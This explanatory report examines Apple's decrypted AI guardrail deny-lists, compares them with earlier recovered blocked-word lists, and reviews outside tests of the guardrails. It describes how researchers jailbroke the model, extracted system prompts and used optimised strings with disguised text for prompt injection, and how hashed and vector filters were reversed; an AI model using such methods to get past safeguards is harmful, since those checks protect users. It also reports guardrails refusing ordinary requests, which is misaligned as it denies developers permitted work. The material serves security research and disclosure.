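Another reader found the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in the Spanish version. The 12 names include rivals from opposing parties in Britain, New Zealand and South Africa, so the list is hard to read as favouring one side. It was also partly out of date by June 2025, since Zuma had left office in 2018 and Johnson, Truss and Ardern had all left by early 2023. A commenter said that somebody would have to keep revising such a list, and that people share names. The commenter's example was John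 Howard, who was prime minister of Australia while a well-known Australian television actor had the same name.

Apple's reasons for listing these people are unknown. Some commenters suggested that Apple wanted to prevent fake photographs of politicians being arrested. Others pointed to the risk that the phone might suggest a reply wishing a politician dead. One attributed the entry for Ocasio-Cortez to the pornographic fakes made of her, and another asked how that would explain the entry for Boris Johnson. A few thought Apple was trying to steer public opinion. The lists do not include reasons, so they cannot confirm any of these explanations.

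Accounts of the CN data don't agree very well. One reader described a long list of sexual terms and some religious subjects, but little else that was political. Another reportedly found the misspelling of Ardern's name in a CN region file, which suggests that the file lists foreign politicians. The two readers may have opened files for different features.

The file with rules for avoiding the subject of death also corrects the capitalisation of Apple's product names in text the model has written, such as by changing "imac" to "iMac". Some commenters thought trademark law required this. Others replied that a company has to use its trademarks properly in its own trade, but that this does not extend to a customer's email. Apple may simply have used an existing replacement mechanism for house style.

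The label "safety" is too narrow for what the files do. Corrections to capitalisation can also misfire. According to one commenter, the iPhone keyboard for years changed the name of the text editor Emacs to "eMacs", after the eMac, an old Apple computer.

Some entries are nonsense phrases. "Granular mango serpent" appears in many files, and the rules for a code-writing feature include "xylophone copious opportunity defined elephant", whose initials spell XCODE, the name of Apple's programming tool. A commenter suggested that the first phrase's initials, GMS, stand for "Generative Model Safety", and BlueFalconHD agreed that these were test entries. An engineer can type such a phrase to check that the filter has loaded without typing a slur, and customers are unlikely to write it by accident.

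Readers proposed other explanations, including a trap for people who copy Apple's models and a code name for a truly forbidden phrase. The testing explanation needs fewer assumptions and accounts for the initials. It also fits the results reported by comex and by a commenter, who used the phrase in the Notes app, asked for a rewrite and got the message "Writing tools unavailable".

The collection had so many test entries that two readers wondered whether all of it was test data. BlueFalconHD answered that it also had real rules, and that requests containing phrases from the lists failed when sent through Shortcuts (Apple's automation app) or the Foundation Models framework. Both can be true, since some features appear to have had extensive lists in June 2025, while Apple had installed little more than a placeholder for others.

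### What the files leave out

The most important omission from the decrypted files is the guardrail models. BlueFalconHD said in trebligdivad's thread that the lists were an extra layer and that a separate safety model caught plenty more. Nobody could easily extract what that model would catch, BlueFalconHD added. By this account, the lists run first so that the device can stop obvious cases without loading the larger model. BlueFalconHD thought the safety model combined a language model with some text classification, but was still working this out.

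This fits with the way Macs load guardrail models from separate disk images. *From Smart to Smarter*, a post on the forum of Jamf, which makes software for managing Apple devices, also lists a separate component called `com.apple.fm.language.safety_guardrail.base` among those named in a Mac's logs.

This limits what anyone can conclude from a missing word. "Unalive" may be absent from the death list because Apple overlooked it, because the guardrail model already handles it, or because Apple is willing to let the feature summarise it. Complaints about blocked text are ambiguous for the same reason. Developers in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* reported refusals of mainstream political news and of articles about someone dying. Both subjects appear in the override files, but a guardrail model could also have caused the refusals.

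The files also come from the client, so they would not include any rules that Apple applies only on its servers. The Jamf post lists the features that summarise text or turn it into tables or bullet points under component names containing "server", and its writer takes this as a sign that they use Private Cloud Compute. The published rules may therefore be only part of the checking for those features.

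The rules have no commentary explaining when or why Apple added each entry, so a reader can't tell whether an entry was a response to a real failure, a precaution, or a term copied from an older list.

### Since June 2025

No later decrypted set of override files appears to have become public, so the published rules reflect a single point in 2025. There is also no public account of Apple changing how it protects these files. Apple has revised its guardrails since then, but developers still report false alarms. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, one developer asked how to get a harmless sporting name past the checks on iOS 27. The June 2025 files can't show whether a list or a model blocked the name.

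The 2026 census by Agyemang and colleagues doesn't cover the override files, because it looked at Core ML models and those files are encrypted separately. None of the three problems they reported to Apple concerns the deny-lists.

The most similar later discovery came from the iPhone's keyboard. In September 2026 the researcher Derik Kauffman noticed that swipe-typing, or sliding a finger from letter to letter, had trouble with "white man" but not "black man". He used two AI coding tools, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, to look for the cause, and found a multilingual list in the operating system. Hindustan Times' *Apple's autocomplete restrictions include 'Dictator Trump' and 'Sleepy Joe,' researcher finds*, which carries a November 2026 Reuters report, gives his conservative estimate that the list contains about 100,000 words and phrases, not counting Chinese characters.

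This list has a much milder effect than a reject rule in an override file. The keyboard does not suggest the phrase, but the user can still type it letter by letter. Reuters tried a small sample and found every phrase hard to swipe or missing from the suggestions. "United Ireland", for instance, often came out as "United Iceland". Apple did not comment on the list's size or on particular political terms, but said it had set up the keyboard to avoid suggestions that might be inappropriate or offensive.

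Kauffman's list seems better adapted to local politics than the Danish reply list was. Its Hindi entries include jibes at both Narendra Modi and his main opponent, Rahul Gandhi, and its Hebrew entries include the phrase "occupied territories". The two lists belong to different software, so the comparison doesn't show that Apple has improved the override files in the same way.

The behaviour predates 2026. In the July 2025 Hacker News thread, a commenter called hopelite complained that an iPhone would not let people swipe-type "white woman" and would even change the first word. Another user dismissed the claim as "complete bollocks". Kauffman's discovery of the file more than a year later makes hopelite's account much more credible.

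## Blocked-word lists recovered from earlier client software

Apple's keyboard list had a predecessor on Android. In late 2013, Wired reported on about 1,400 words that Google's keyboard would not suggest in Android 4.4 (KitKat). Google had published the source code, so anyone could find the words by opening a file. Other vendors encrypted their lists, hashed them, or turned them into rows of numbers. Outsiders recovered entries from those lists too, but couldn't always be sure the entries were correct.

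### Lists stored as readable text

The 1,400 words were less than 1% of a 165,000-word dictionary, according to GMA News's *Welcome to the weird world of Android's banned words*. Many were obscenities, but Salon's *"Lactation" and "uterus" among Android's bizarre list of banned words* (2013) also listed "Tampax", "sex" and, for no obvious reason, "thud". IOL noted that the keyboard would help users type "marijuana" and "bong" but not "condom". Google declined to comment on how it had chosen the words.

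Owners could still type any of these words in full. Laptop Mag's *How to Disable Google's Autosuggestion Filter in Android 4.4 KitKat* explains that they could also turn the filter off by unchecking a box labelled "Block Offensive Words". Keeping such a list secret would achieve very little, since anyone who wants the blocked words can unblock them in the settings menu.

Like the Android list, Apple's 2025 lists for suggested email replies stop the software from offering awkward words on the user's behalf. The Android list is cruder because it marks individual dictionary words, while Apple's rules can match phrases and patterns. The Android list also never changes or rejects what the user has written.

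Lithuania's National Cyber Security Centre reported in its *Assessment of cybersecurity of mobile devices supporting 5G technology sold in Lithuania* (2021) that seven built-in apps on Xiaomi's Mi 10T 5G downloaded a file called `MiAdBlacklistConfig` from a server in Singapore. The apps included the browser, the music player and a cleaning tool. Each saved the file in its own folder and recorded the date so that it could fetch a new copy later.

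The file was readable JSON with 449 entries in Chinese. Some were predictable targets of Chinese political censorship, such as "Free Tibet", "Voice of America" and "Long live Taiwan's independence". Others were less predictable, such as "Women's Committee", the Palestine Liberation Organisation and al-Qaeda's North African branch.

The centre also recovered code that used the list; nobody reported recovering such code for Apple's 2024 prompts. The function the centre published compares an advertisement's title, then its body text, with each entry. If it finds a match, it logs the word and reports the advertisement as blocked.

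Lithuania's Ministry of National Defence said that the phone would automatically block content the user was downloading if it contained a keyword. However, the code that the centre printed as evidence handles only advertisements, and both the file's name and the server's address contain "ad". Other code on the phone could have used the same list for other content, but the printed function is not evidence of that.

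The filter was also off on phones sold in Lithuania. The centre saw Mi Browser download the file but not use it to filter anything, and found that Xiaomi's code disabled the function in the European Union. The ministry was worried that Xiaomi still updated the list and could turn the filter on remotely without the owner's permission. Tautvydas Bakšys of the centre added that a future list could contain words in Latin letters.

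The Independent's *Xiaomi phones seem to have a built-in ‘censorship’ blacklist* reports that the deputy defence minister advised people to get rid of the Chinese phones they already owned. It also reports a second examination by XDA Developers, a website for people who modify their phones, which counted 2,210 entries, including the names of other phone brands. An advertising department has a reason to block rival brands that a political censor lacks, so at least part of the list probably set out which advertisements Xiaomi would carry. The two counts may differ because the examiners downloaded different versions.

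Xiaomi replied that it respected its users' legal rights and complied with European data protection law. Android Authority pointed out that Xiaomi had not denied in its reply that the phones could filter content or that it sent keyword lists to its apps.

Xiaomi delivered its list much as Apple delivers MobileAsset downloads, so the file on a device may change from one month to the next. Judging by the printed code, Xiaomi's list controlled which advertisements people saw, and few people would notice a missing advertisement. The list had nothing to do with a language model.

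A vendor can also ship a list that its software never uses. In *Cross-Country Exposure* (2022), Citizen Lab examined MY2022, the official app for people attending the Beijing Winter Olympics. The Android version included a file, `illegalwords.txt`, with 2,442 terms, mostly in Chinese and many of them political. The app also had functions for checking text against the file, but Citizen Lab found nothing that called them.

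Describing that file as "the words the Olympics app censors" would have been wrong. There is stronger evidence that Apple's decrypted safety override files block phrases, because BlueFalconHD and comex triggered refusals with phrases from them. That evidence covers only the entries and features they tried.

### Encrypted lists in chat programs

TOM-Skype, the version of Skype that the Chinese company TOM Online distributed in China, downloaded a keyword file and checked chat messages against it on the user's computer. TOM Online encrypted the file but had to leave the key where the program could access it. BlueFalconHD exploited the same weakness in Apple's software more than a decade later.

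In *Three Researchers, Five Conjectures* (2011), Jeffrey Knockel, Jedidiah Crandall and Jared Saia described how they worked out TOM-Skype's method for decrypting its lists, which let them read the entries. The entries ranged from obscenities to passages copied from protest instructions, including one that named a McDonald's in Chengdu. Other keywords triggered surveillance, and most of those concerned demolitions in Beijing.

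Once the researchers knew the download addresses and the keys, they could collect each new list without waiting for the program to fetch it. Crandall, Knockel and colleagues did this daily for TOM-Skype and another chat program, Sina UC. In *Chat program censorship and surveillance in China* (2013), they compared more than a year and a half of changes to the lists with events in the news.

If a company adds a phrase to its blocked-word list the day after a protest, the date is evidence of its motive. The GitHub copy of Apple's files is a single snapshot, so it doesn't show when phrases were added. Someone who decrypted Apple's files after every update could build a comparable history of changes, at least until Apple changed the encryption.

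TOM-Skype's filter had a very different purpose from an assistant's deny-list. It censored messages between people under a government's rules and reported some matching messages to a server. The published Apple rules apply only to a model's input and output, and none of the six kinds of rule reports anything to a server.

### GitHub Copilot's hashed list

GitHub Copilot suggests code as a developer types. In its 2021 preview, the model ran on servers, but the software on the developer's computer included a list of blocked words. Copilot checked both the text sent to the model and the model's output against this list, so this is the earlier case most like Apple's deny-lists.

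GitHub had stored the blocked words as hashes. A hash function turns text of any length into a fixed-length number, and the same text always gives the same number. To check a word, the software hashes it and looks for the result on the list. The list had 1,170 entries, according to *Banned*, a notice from New York University. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at the university, recovered words from the list.

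Dolan-Gavitt used a dictionary attack, running many candidate words through the same hash function and looking for results that matched the list. GitHub couldn't withhold the function, because the software needed it to check the developer's text. GitHub also couldn't limit the number of guesses, because the search ran on Dolan-Gavitt's machine.

Dolan-Gavitt (2021), in *JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format*, published the function as a plug-in for John the Ripper, a well-known password-guessing program. The calculation starts with the number 352,960,512. For each character, it multiplies the running total by 33 and keeps the last 32 bits. It then combines the result with the character's numerical code by exclusive-or (XOR), which flips the total's bits wherever the code has a 1:

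`new total = (33 × old total, modulo 2^32) XOR character code`

The plug-in comes with seven test strings, one of which is "xxx". The code for "x" is 120, so the calculation goes like this:

| Text so far | Running total |
|---|---|
| (start) | 352,960,512 |
| x | 3,057,762,424 |
| xx | 2,121,912,064 |
| xxx | 1,303,621,496 |

The last number is 4db3af78 in hexadecimal, the value Dolan-Gavitt gives for this string. A computer can do millions of these calculations per second.

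The hash also has no salt, which is a random value added to each entry before hashing. Dolan-Gavitt could therefore hash each candidate once and compare the result with the whole list, whereas a different salt for each entry would have required 1,170 hashes per candidate. His code calls the function `obfuscateWord`. If GitHub chose that name, its aim may have been as modest as Apple's apparently was.

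NYU's examples of the recovered entries include "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". NYU doesn't say what share of the 1,170 entries Dolan-Gavitt recovered. He called the approach "really just a list of bad words". He thought some entries were there more to save GitHub from embarrassment than to protect users, and suggested that no company wants to be the subject of the next viral thread about an AI misbehaving.

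One of the test strings, "qrsqrt", may come from such a thread. `Q_rsqrt` is a function from the video game *Quake III Arena*, and in 2021 a programmer showed Copilot reproducing it, including the swearing in the original comments. A test string is not necessarily on the blocked list, and the seven test strings also include "password". But if GitHub blocked the function's name, it was using the list as a quick patch, which is how Apple's technical report describes the overrides list.

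Developers noticed the blocking without seeing any list. In the GitHub discussion *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, they complained that Copilot stopped making suggestions in files containing "gender" or "sex". One worked in the fashion industry, where databases ordinarily include age and gender. Another suggested putting `x_` in front of the troublesome word. The person who opened the discussion called the behaviour a bug because it was "unexpected and undocumented".

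Complaints alone can't show which layer caused the problem, as with Apple. But anyone with the hashes could check whether "gender" was on the list by hashing the word and looking for a match.

### What a match proves

A 32-bit hash has 2^32 possible values, or about 4.29 billion. Far more phrases than that are possible, so each value must correspond to many phrases. Dolan-Gavitt set the `FMT_NOT_EXACT` flag in his plug-in to indicate that the format can produce false matches.

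The expected number of accidental matches is easy to estimate if the hash spreads text evenly over its range:

`accidental matches = candidates × entries ÷ 2^32`

Testing a dictionary of 500,000 words against the 1,170 entries would take 585 million comparisons. Dividing by 4.29 billion gives about 0.14 expected accidental matches, so if the search finds 800 words, all 800 are probably genuine. The entries that surprised people most in NYU's notice, such as "Palestine" and "communist", are single words, so there is little reason to suspect an accidental match.

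Recovered phrases are much less certain than single words, because the same 500,000 words make 250 billion ordered pairs. Testing them all would give about 68,000 accidental matches, an average of 58 for each entry on the list. If an entry is a two-word insult, the search will find it along with dozens of unrelated pairs, such as "walnut treaty", that have the same hash. A person has to decide which pair GitHub is likely to have meant.

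People can usually pick out the real phrase because most random pairs are nonsense. But if one accidental pair in 10,000 looked like something a company might block, the full search would produce about seven convincing phrases that GitHub had never listed. Seven mistakes would hardly affect a general impression of the list, but they would matter a great deal to a journalist whose story depended on one shocking phrase. Readers' expectations also affect the choice, since a person looking for political bias will tend to pick the political phrase from a set of 58.

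The ambiguity grows quickly when someone tries every possible string of letters:

| Candidates | How many | Accidental matches per entry |
|---|---|---|
| All strings of 6 lowercase letters | 309 million | 0.07 |
| All strings of 7 | 8 billion | 1.9 |
| All strings of 8 | 209 billion | 49 |
| All ordered pairs of 500,000 words | 250 billion | 58 |
| All strings of 11 | 3.7 quadrillion | about 855,000 |

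Dolan-Gavitt wrote a program for the last of these searches and posted it under his GitHub name, moyix. The program runs on a graphics card, divides the 3.7 quadrillion strings among 65,536 parallel threads, and prints every string that has a given hash. If the entry is an 11-letter word, the output will include it along with roughly 855,000 other strings, almost all gibberish. The program tries only the letters a to z, so it can't find an entry containing a space.

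Computing power was not a serious obstacle. In September 2021 a commenter called Sc00bz reported a "meet in the middle" attack that covered all 11-letter strings in about a minute on an ordinary processor. Such attacks work because a program can run the hash backwards as well as forwards. It could, for example, calculate forwards from the starting number through every possible set of five letters, then backwards from the target through every set of six, and look for matching totals. That takes about 320 million calculations instead of 3.7 quadrillion.

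A 256-bit hash would have made the attacker's results more reliable, because accidental matches would practically never happen and a match would confirm the guess. Single words would have been no safer unless GitHub had also used a deliberately slow hash or kept the lookup private. The short hash had a small drawback for users, since a harmless phrase had about one chance in 3.7 million of matching an entry by accident.

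Apple could not have hashed its rules in the same way. Changing one letter of a text gives an unrelated hash, so a hash matches only the exact original text. A pattern rule has to match several variants, so the software needs it in readable form. Hashing every variant separately would be practical only for the simplest patterns.

### Concepts stored as vectors

Stable Diffusion is an image generator whose developers released its code and weights in August 2022. It came with a filter that replaced some pictures with a black square. Anyone could read the filter's code, but the developers stored the blocked concepts only as vectors, which are long lists of numbers.

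The filter relied on CLIP, a model from OpenAI that converts both pictures and text into vectors. CLIP gives a picture and a suitable caption vectors that point in similar directions. The developers had put each blocked concept through CLIP as text and saved the result. Whenever Stable Diffusion made a picture, the filter put the picture through CLIP and measured its cosine similarity to each saved vector:

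`similarity(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)`

Two vectors with the same direction score 1, and two at right angles score 0. Each concept had its own threshold. If the threshold for "nude" were 0.20, the filter would block a picture that scored 0.24 and allow one that scored 0.17.

Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, recovered the concepts by another dictionary attack. They ran candidate words and phrases through CLIP and looked for vectors that matched the saved ones. The filter blocked 17 concepts, all sexual. Three more concepts described young children, and a picture that matched one of these faced stricter thresholds for the 17 blocked concepts. No concept covered violence or gore, and Rando and colleagues found it easy to generate disturbing pictures that passed the filter.

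A blocked word is easier to guess from its vector than from its hash. Someone who tries "naked" against the hash of "nude" learns only that the guess is wrong. If the developers stored "nude" as a vector, "naked" gets a high similarity score, so the guesser knows to try similar words. Phrases are also easier to confirm, because two different phrases are very unlikely to match on hundreds of numbers by chance. The developers couldn't avoid giving this help, because the filter works by recognising things close to a listed concept.

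This design falls between a deny-list and a guardrail model. Like a deny-list, it has a definite set of entries that somebody chose, and anyone who reads them can see gaps, such as the lack of entries for violence. But nobody can tell from the entries alone which pictures the filter will block, because that depends on how CLIP encodes each picture. Secrecy did little to keep the filter in place, because Stable Diffusion's users had the source code and could delete the check.

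### NeuralHash: the function without the list

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to compare photos that users were uploading to iCloud with a database of known child sexual abuse images. The phone would use a neural network called NeuralHash to reduce each photo to a 96-bit fingerprint. Apple designed the network so that a resized or compressed copy of a photo would normally have the same fingerprint as the original.

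Less than two weeks later, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published instructions for extracting NeuralHash from Apple's operating systems, which already included it, and converting it to a standard format. Anyone could then calculate fingerprints on an ordinary computer.

Apple's database of photo fingerprints did not leak. Apple planned to encrypt the fingerprints with a secret kept on its servers, so that a phone could not determine whether a photo had matched. A dictionary attack requires both the hash function and the list of hashes, and Dolan-Gavitt had both for Copilot. People with a copy of NeuralHash could fingerprint any number of photos, but they had no list to compare the results with.

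People could still use the function without the list. Within a day or so, programmers had produced different pictures with identical fingerprints. With an evenly spread 96-bit hash, the chance of two pictures matching by accident is about one in 8 × 10^28. But a program with access to the network can calculate which small changes to a picture will bring its fingerprint closer to a chosen one. A person could also edit a picture and check privately whether its fingerprint had changed. Apple responded that the extracted network was a generic version, not the final one, and abandoned the plan in December 2022.

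This protection would be hard to apply to an assistant's deny-list. Apple's plan worked only because the phone did not need the result of the photo match, which Apple's servers would determine later. An assistant needs the result immediately to choose between showing a summary and an error, and the user sees which one appears.

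## Tests of how Apple's guardrails behave

Anyone who can send requests to Apple's model can study its guardrails by recording which requests fail. Several people and companies have done so since Apple opened its on-device model to outside developers in June 2025. Their results are a baseline for judging how much more people can learn from the shipped files.

Security researchers have mostly measured how much harmful text gets through Apple's guardrails. Evidence about the guardrails blocking harmless text comes mainly from app developers' complaints.

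### CyCraft's test of the first beta

CyCraft's *A First Look* describes tests on a MacBook Pro running the first beta of macOS 26, as of 21 June 2025. CyCraft is a security company that sells AI-based threat management, so it has a commercial interest in persuading people that AI models need testing. That interest is less of a concern here because the results were mostly favourable to Apple.

CyCraft took its test prompts from open research collections and ran them on Apple's model and several others of roughly similar size. The first set had 196 injection attempts. In each one, the system prompt contained a safety policy that the user's prompt was meant to override. CyCraft calls this prompt injection, although the hostile text came from the user rather than an email or web page. CyCraft used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each reply had departed from the policy, and counted a `guardrailViolation`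 error as a successful defence.

The other sets had 2,280 jailbreak prompts and 300 attempts to make the model reveal its system prompt. These are the scores that CyCraft published, with higher numbers meaning better resistance:

| Model | Injection | Jailbreak | Prompt extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model | 70.4% | 99.5% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 69.5% | 95.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55.1% | 92.9% | 44.1% |
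| Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | 69.5% | not given | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen3-Reasoning | not given | 98.6% | not given |

In the injection test, 138 of the 196 attempts against Apple's model failed and 58 succeeded. Apple's model beat GPT-4.1-nano and Qwen by only about two prompts, and with a test this small its score could easily be 6 percentage points too high or too low by chance. CyCraft claims first place for Apple on jailbreaks and prompt extraction but not on injection. For injection, it names three models that Apple's beat and leaves out two others it tested, the DeepSeek model and Gemma3-4B.

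For jailbreaks, GPT-4o-mini graded each reply on whether the model had refused and on how convincing and specific the answer was. An error from the guardrail again received the full score. According to CyCraft, the guardrail stopped most of these prompts before the model wrote anything, so the 99.5% score largely measures the guardrail. CyCraft doesn't mention using a guardrail with any of the other models, which makes the comparison a little unfair to them.

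Some of the resistance that CyCraft measured may have come from a guardrail that blocked too much, since one that blocked every request would have scored 100%. CyCraft checked that the model would explain how to make tea, but reports no larger test with harmless prompts. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a developer working on camping advice during the same series of betas complained that more than half of their prompts failed, including ones about purifying water and where to pitch a tent.

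CyCraft tested prompt extraction without a judge model. It wrote its own system prompts, tried various ways of getting the model to repeat them, and measured the longest sequence of words that appeared in the same order in both the prompt and the reply. A model that leaked its instructions in translation or loose paraphrase would still score well on this measure. The prompts were also of the kind an app developer might write, so the test does not measure how easily Siri would reveal Apple's.

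CyCraft then tested Apple's advice to put important instructions in capitals. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the safety policies with their key terms in capitals, and the injection score rose from 70.4% to 76.0%, a gain of 11 prompts. CyCraft called this significant but did not report how many individual results changed. The gain would be strong evidence for the capitals if 11 attacks stopped working and none started to, but chance could explain it if 30 stopped working and 19 started to.

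In the last part of the study, a second model rewrote each of 50 harmful requests after seeing how Apple's model had replied, repeating this until it succeeded or ran out of attempts. CyCraft's staff read the results and found 13 replies (26%) with technical detail that an attacker might be able to use, and five more that were borderline.

In CyCraft's two published examples, the rewritten requests present a crime as a simulation or as academic research, which takes them some way from the original requests. One reply describes a simulated network intrusion and gives advice on defending against it, which a security course might also cover. CyCraft sensibly declined to call 26% a success rate, but the exercise shows that a tester without access to any of the rules could find wording that the guardrail accepted.

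### RSAC's injection attack

RSAC, which hosts the RSAC security conference, studied prompt injection in the strict sense. In its scenario, an app uses Apple's on-device model to process emails, web pages or documents, and an attacker who controls some of that text wants the app to show the user something that Apple's filters would normally block.

The attack combined two techniques. The first uses a string of apparent gibberish, produced by an optimisation program, that makes a model likely to follow whatever instruction accompanies it. The second disguises forbidden text so that the filters don't recognise it but a person can still read it on screen.

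RSAC's *Rotten Apples* describes test prompts built from three collections: ordinary tasks, such as correcting text to American spelling; offensive or harmful sentences; and paragraphs from random Wikipedia articles. For each test, the researchers picked one item from each collection at random, hid the attack in the Wikipedia text, and sent the combined prompt to Apple's model through the operating system. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* reports a 76% success rate over 100 such prompts.

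The 76% rate comes from 100 prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 84%. RSAC wrote the harmful sentences to trigger the filters, but does not report sending all of them undisguised as a control. If the filters would have allowed a few of them anyway, the 76% slightly overstates how often the disguise was needed.

CyCraft's 99.5% and RSAC's 76% are compatible. CyCraft used fixed jailbreak prompts from public research, whereas RSAC designed its attack to get past Apple's specific set of filters. The two also used different software versions and definitions of success.

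RSAC's researchers inferred how the filters work by testing which calls failed. Their account gives no sign that they used extracted files or weights, and they wrote that, as far as they could determine, users and apps could not read the model's weights in plain form. BlueFalconHD's decrypted lists had been public for more than three months when RSAC reported the attack to Apple, but neither of RSAC's posts mentions them.

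RSAC doesn't name the model it used to optimise the string. If the researchers couldn't access Apple's weights, they most likely used an openly available model and found that the string also worked on Apple's. They would then have had white-box access to that model and black-box access to Apple's.

Apple's guardrail models evidently missed disguised words, which a deny-list could also be expected to miss. RSAC's results can't show whether an undisguised sentence would have failed because of a list, a guardrail model or both.

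RSAC reported the attack to Apple on 15 October 2025. Apple strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, released on 24 March 2026, and reviewed RSAC's technical post before publication. heise's *Prompt Injection Attacks on Apple Intelligence* adds that Apple is said to have changed its Private Cloud Compute servers too. According to Fox News, Apple has not publicly detailed every change, and RSAC gives no success rate for the updated software. The 76% success rate therefore applies to systems before 26.4, and it is unclear how much better later versions resist the attack.

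RSAC found no evidence that anyone had used the attack on real victims. Its estimate that 100,000 to 1 million people had vulnerable apps is rough. The researchers counted App Store reviews for apps that Apple had promoted as using the model, then calculated the number of customers by assuming that between 0.5% and 5% of them write a review, which alone accounts for the tenfold range.

### The snooker player

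In August 2026 a developer building an app about professional snooker on the iOS 27 beta described the opposite problem in *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*. When a user asked about a player, the model would call a tool that fetched the player's name, nationality and date of birth from the developer's server. The request "Tell me about Judd Trump", which names a snooker player, failed because the guardrails classified the input or output as potentially sensitive or unsafe.

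Apple provides a setting, `permissiveContentTransformations`, for apps that have to handle sensitive text. With this setting on, the model called the tool and gave a factual answer to the same request. But the setting works only when the model writes ordinary text. The developer wanted guided generation, in which the model fills in a fixed structure, such as a player card with separate fields for name and nationality. Guided generation keeps the default guardrails, which blocked the request again.

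The developer asked Apple whether the model could output only an ID number for the player, with the app adding the name afterwards. That might keep the name out of the model's output, but the user would still have to type it. Apple had not replied in the thread by 26 August.

A rule about Donald Trump may have caused the block, but the override files published in 2025 don't establish this. The 12 rules for politicians that people quoted from the files all require a first name and a surname. A rule of that form for Donald Trump would not match "Judd Trump", but a rule for the surname alone would.

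Some evidence suggests that requests from outside apps pass through override rules. A developer posted an error message in the *Foundation Models* section of Apple's developer forum about a missing set of files called `com.apple.MobileAsset.UAF.FM.Overrides`. BlueFalconHD also reported that phrases from the lists failed when sent through the Foundation Models framework. Apple could have added a surname rule in the year between the published files and the iOS 27 beta.

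A guardrail model could equally have reacted to the surname without any rule. The effect of the permissive setting doesn't show which explanation is right. An Apple engineer in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* described the setting as a way to "turn the guardrails off", so it would presumably remove a block from either source.

More requests would narrow the possibilities. The developer could try "Trump" alone, "Judd" alone, a sentence about a trump card in bridge, and a long paragraph about snooker that includes the player's name. If every text containing "Trump" failed, that would suggest a pattern rule. If the long paragraph passed, a trained classifier would be the better explanation, because it evaluates the whole text. The developer reported no such tests, and even a clear result would be only circumstantial evidence.

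### The study of Private Cloud Compute

Testing the models on Apple's servers is harder. For *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) wanted to ask the server model thousands of questions, but Apple offered outsiders no way to do so at the time. Apple's own features used the model only for fixed tasks such as summarising a text.

The researchers watched the messages between Apple's background programs on a Mac while the Notes app summarised a text. One program, `privatecloudcomputed`, sends requests to the servers, but it accepts requests only from software that has a special permission from Apple. On a Mac set aside for research, they switched off two of the operating system's protections, which let their own program make requests without Apple's approval. They then built a simple chat program that sent each question to the server model with no memory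 of earlier questions.

Each device receives a token that proves it may use Apple's servers, and one token allowed about 1,000 requests before the servers refused more until the next day. Dittmar and colleagues collected more than 60 tokens from devices in their laboratory and sent over 40,000 requests in about 20 hours of testing, according to their conference slides.

Most of the requests came from two standard multiple-choice tests, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which the researchers ran between December 2025 and early March 2026. MMLU covers general knowledge in many subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version with more answer choices. With five worked examples before each MMLU question, as in Apple's 2024 test, the model scored lower than Apple's published figures. When asked to reason step by step, it scored between Apple's 2024 and 2025 results. The researchers repeated some questions during this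 period and found that the model had not changed.

They also compared the model's biases with those of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. In tests from July 2025, the four models disagreed on 14 of 31 versions of the trolley problem, a moral puzzle about whom to save from a runaway tram. In another test, Apple's model refused to choose between identical CVs with different names. When the group changed the system prompt to force a choice, the model always picked the first CV.

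Dittmar and colleagues did not measure the guardrails, and they print no Apple prompt or blocking rule. They mention filters only in their discussion of ethics, where they write that Apple enforces filters similar to those of other AI models. They observed the programs that send data from a Mac to the servers, so they may have seen prompts that they did not publish. Their security findings concern the tokens. For example, some supposedly single-use tokens worked between two and five times. Apple responded by clarifying its documentation but did not change the system.

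The study helps interpret the recovered files because it lists which features used the servers in macOS 15.4. Proofreading, rewriting and changes of tone ran on the Mac. Summaries, key points, lists and tables in Writing Tools used the servers, as the Jamf post's writer had guessed.

Smart Reply in Mail also used Apple's servers, although Apple had stored the feature's prompts on the Mac in 2024. Unless Apple moved the feature to its servers between macOS 15.1 and 15.4, it was storing some instructions on the Mac for a model that ran on its servers.

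### Working back from a refusal to a rule

A test result applies only to the software version tested. In the third beta of iOS 26, a developer in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* asked for the capital of France and got a guardrail error. The same question failed for every other real country the developer tried, but got answers for the fictional Gondor and Westeros. In the fourth beta, it worked for both real and fictional countries. The developer assumed that real country names had triggered a block on political topics. That is plausible, but the results would look the same whether Apple had deleted a list of names, retrained a classifier or raised a threshold between the betas.

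An Apple engineer in that thread asked developers to include their Siri language and region with any report, because these settings also influence the guardrails. Two people can therefore accurately report different results for the same sentence on the same version.

Guardrail errors can have causes other than blocked content, so a test that counts every error as a blocked topic can give false results. *How to fix guardRailViolationError with Foundation Models on XCode 26* (2025) describes a developer who received the error for harmless prompts even though the system reported that the model was available. The Mac was set to US English and Siri to Australian English, and the model files had not downloaded. Changing Siri's language started the download and fixed the error.

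Repeating a request is a sensible precaution, but the results can be hard to interpret. Another developer reported that identical requests to analyse harmless songs through Private Cloud Compute on iOS 27 failed only some of the time. A pattern rule applied to the input should give the same result every time. But the model may word its answer differently on each attempt, so a fixed rule applied to the output, such as a blocked-word list, could block some answers and not others.

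Some developers need to know why the guardrails blocked a request, and testing is a poor substitute for a specific error message. In *Improved Guardrails Error Handling*, the maker of an app that interrupts social media use explained that many of its users have ADHD or struggle with their mental health. The app asks Apple's model whether the user seems to be in deep distress so it can show details of crisis support, but the guardrails often block that request. The developer asked Apple for more specific errors because the app can't tell distress from other sensitive subjects when it receives only a general error.

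If a blocked-word list caused the failure, a tester can usually find the offending words. Suppose one word causes a 1,000-word article to fail. The tester submits each half separately, keeps the half that fails, and splits it again. After about ten rounds, only that word is left. This method is unreliable with a guardrail model, which may block the whole article but accept every piece of it.

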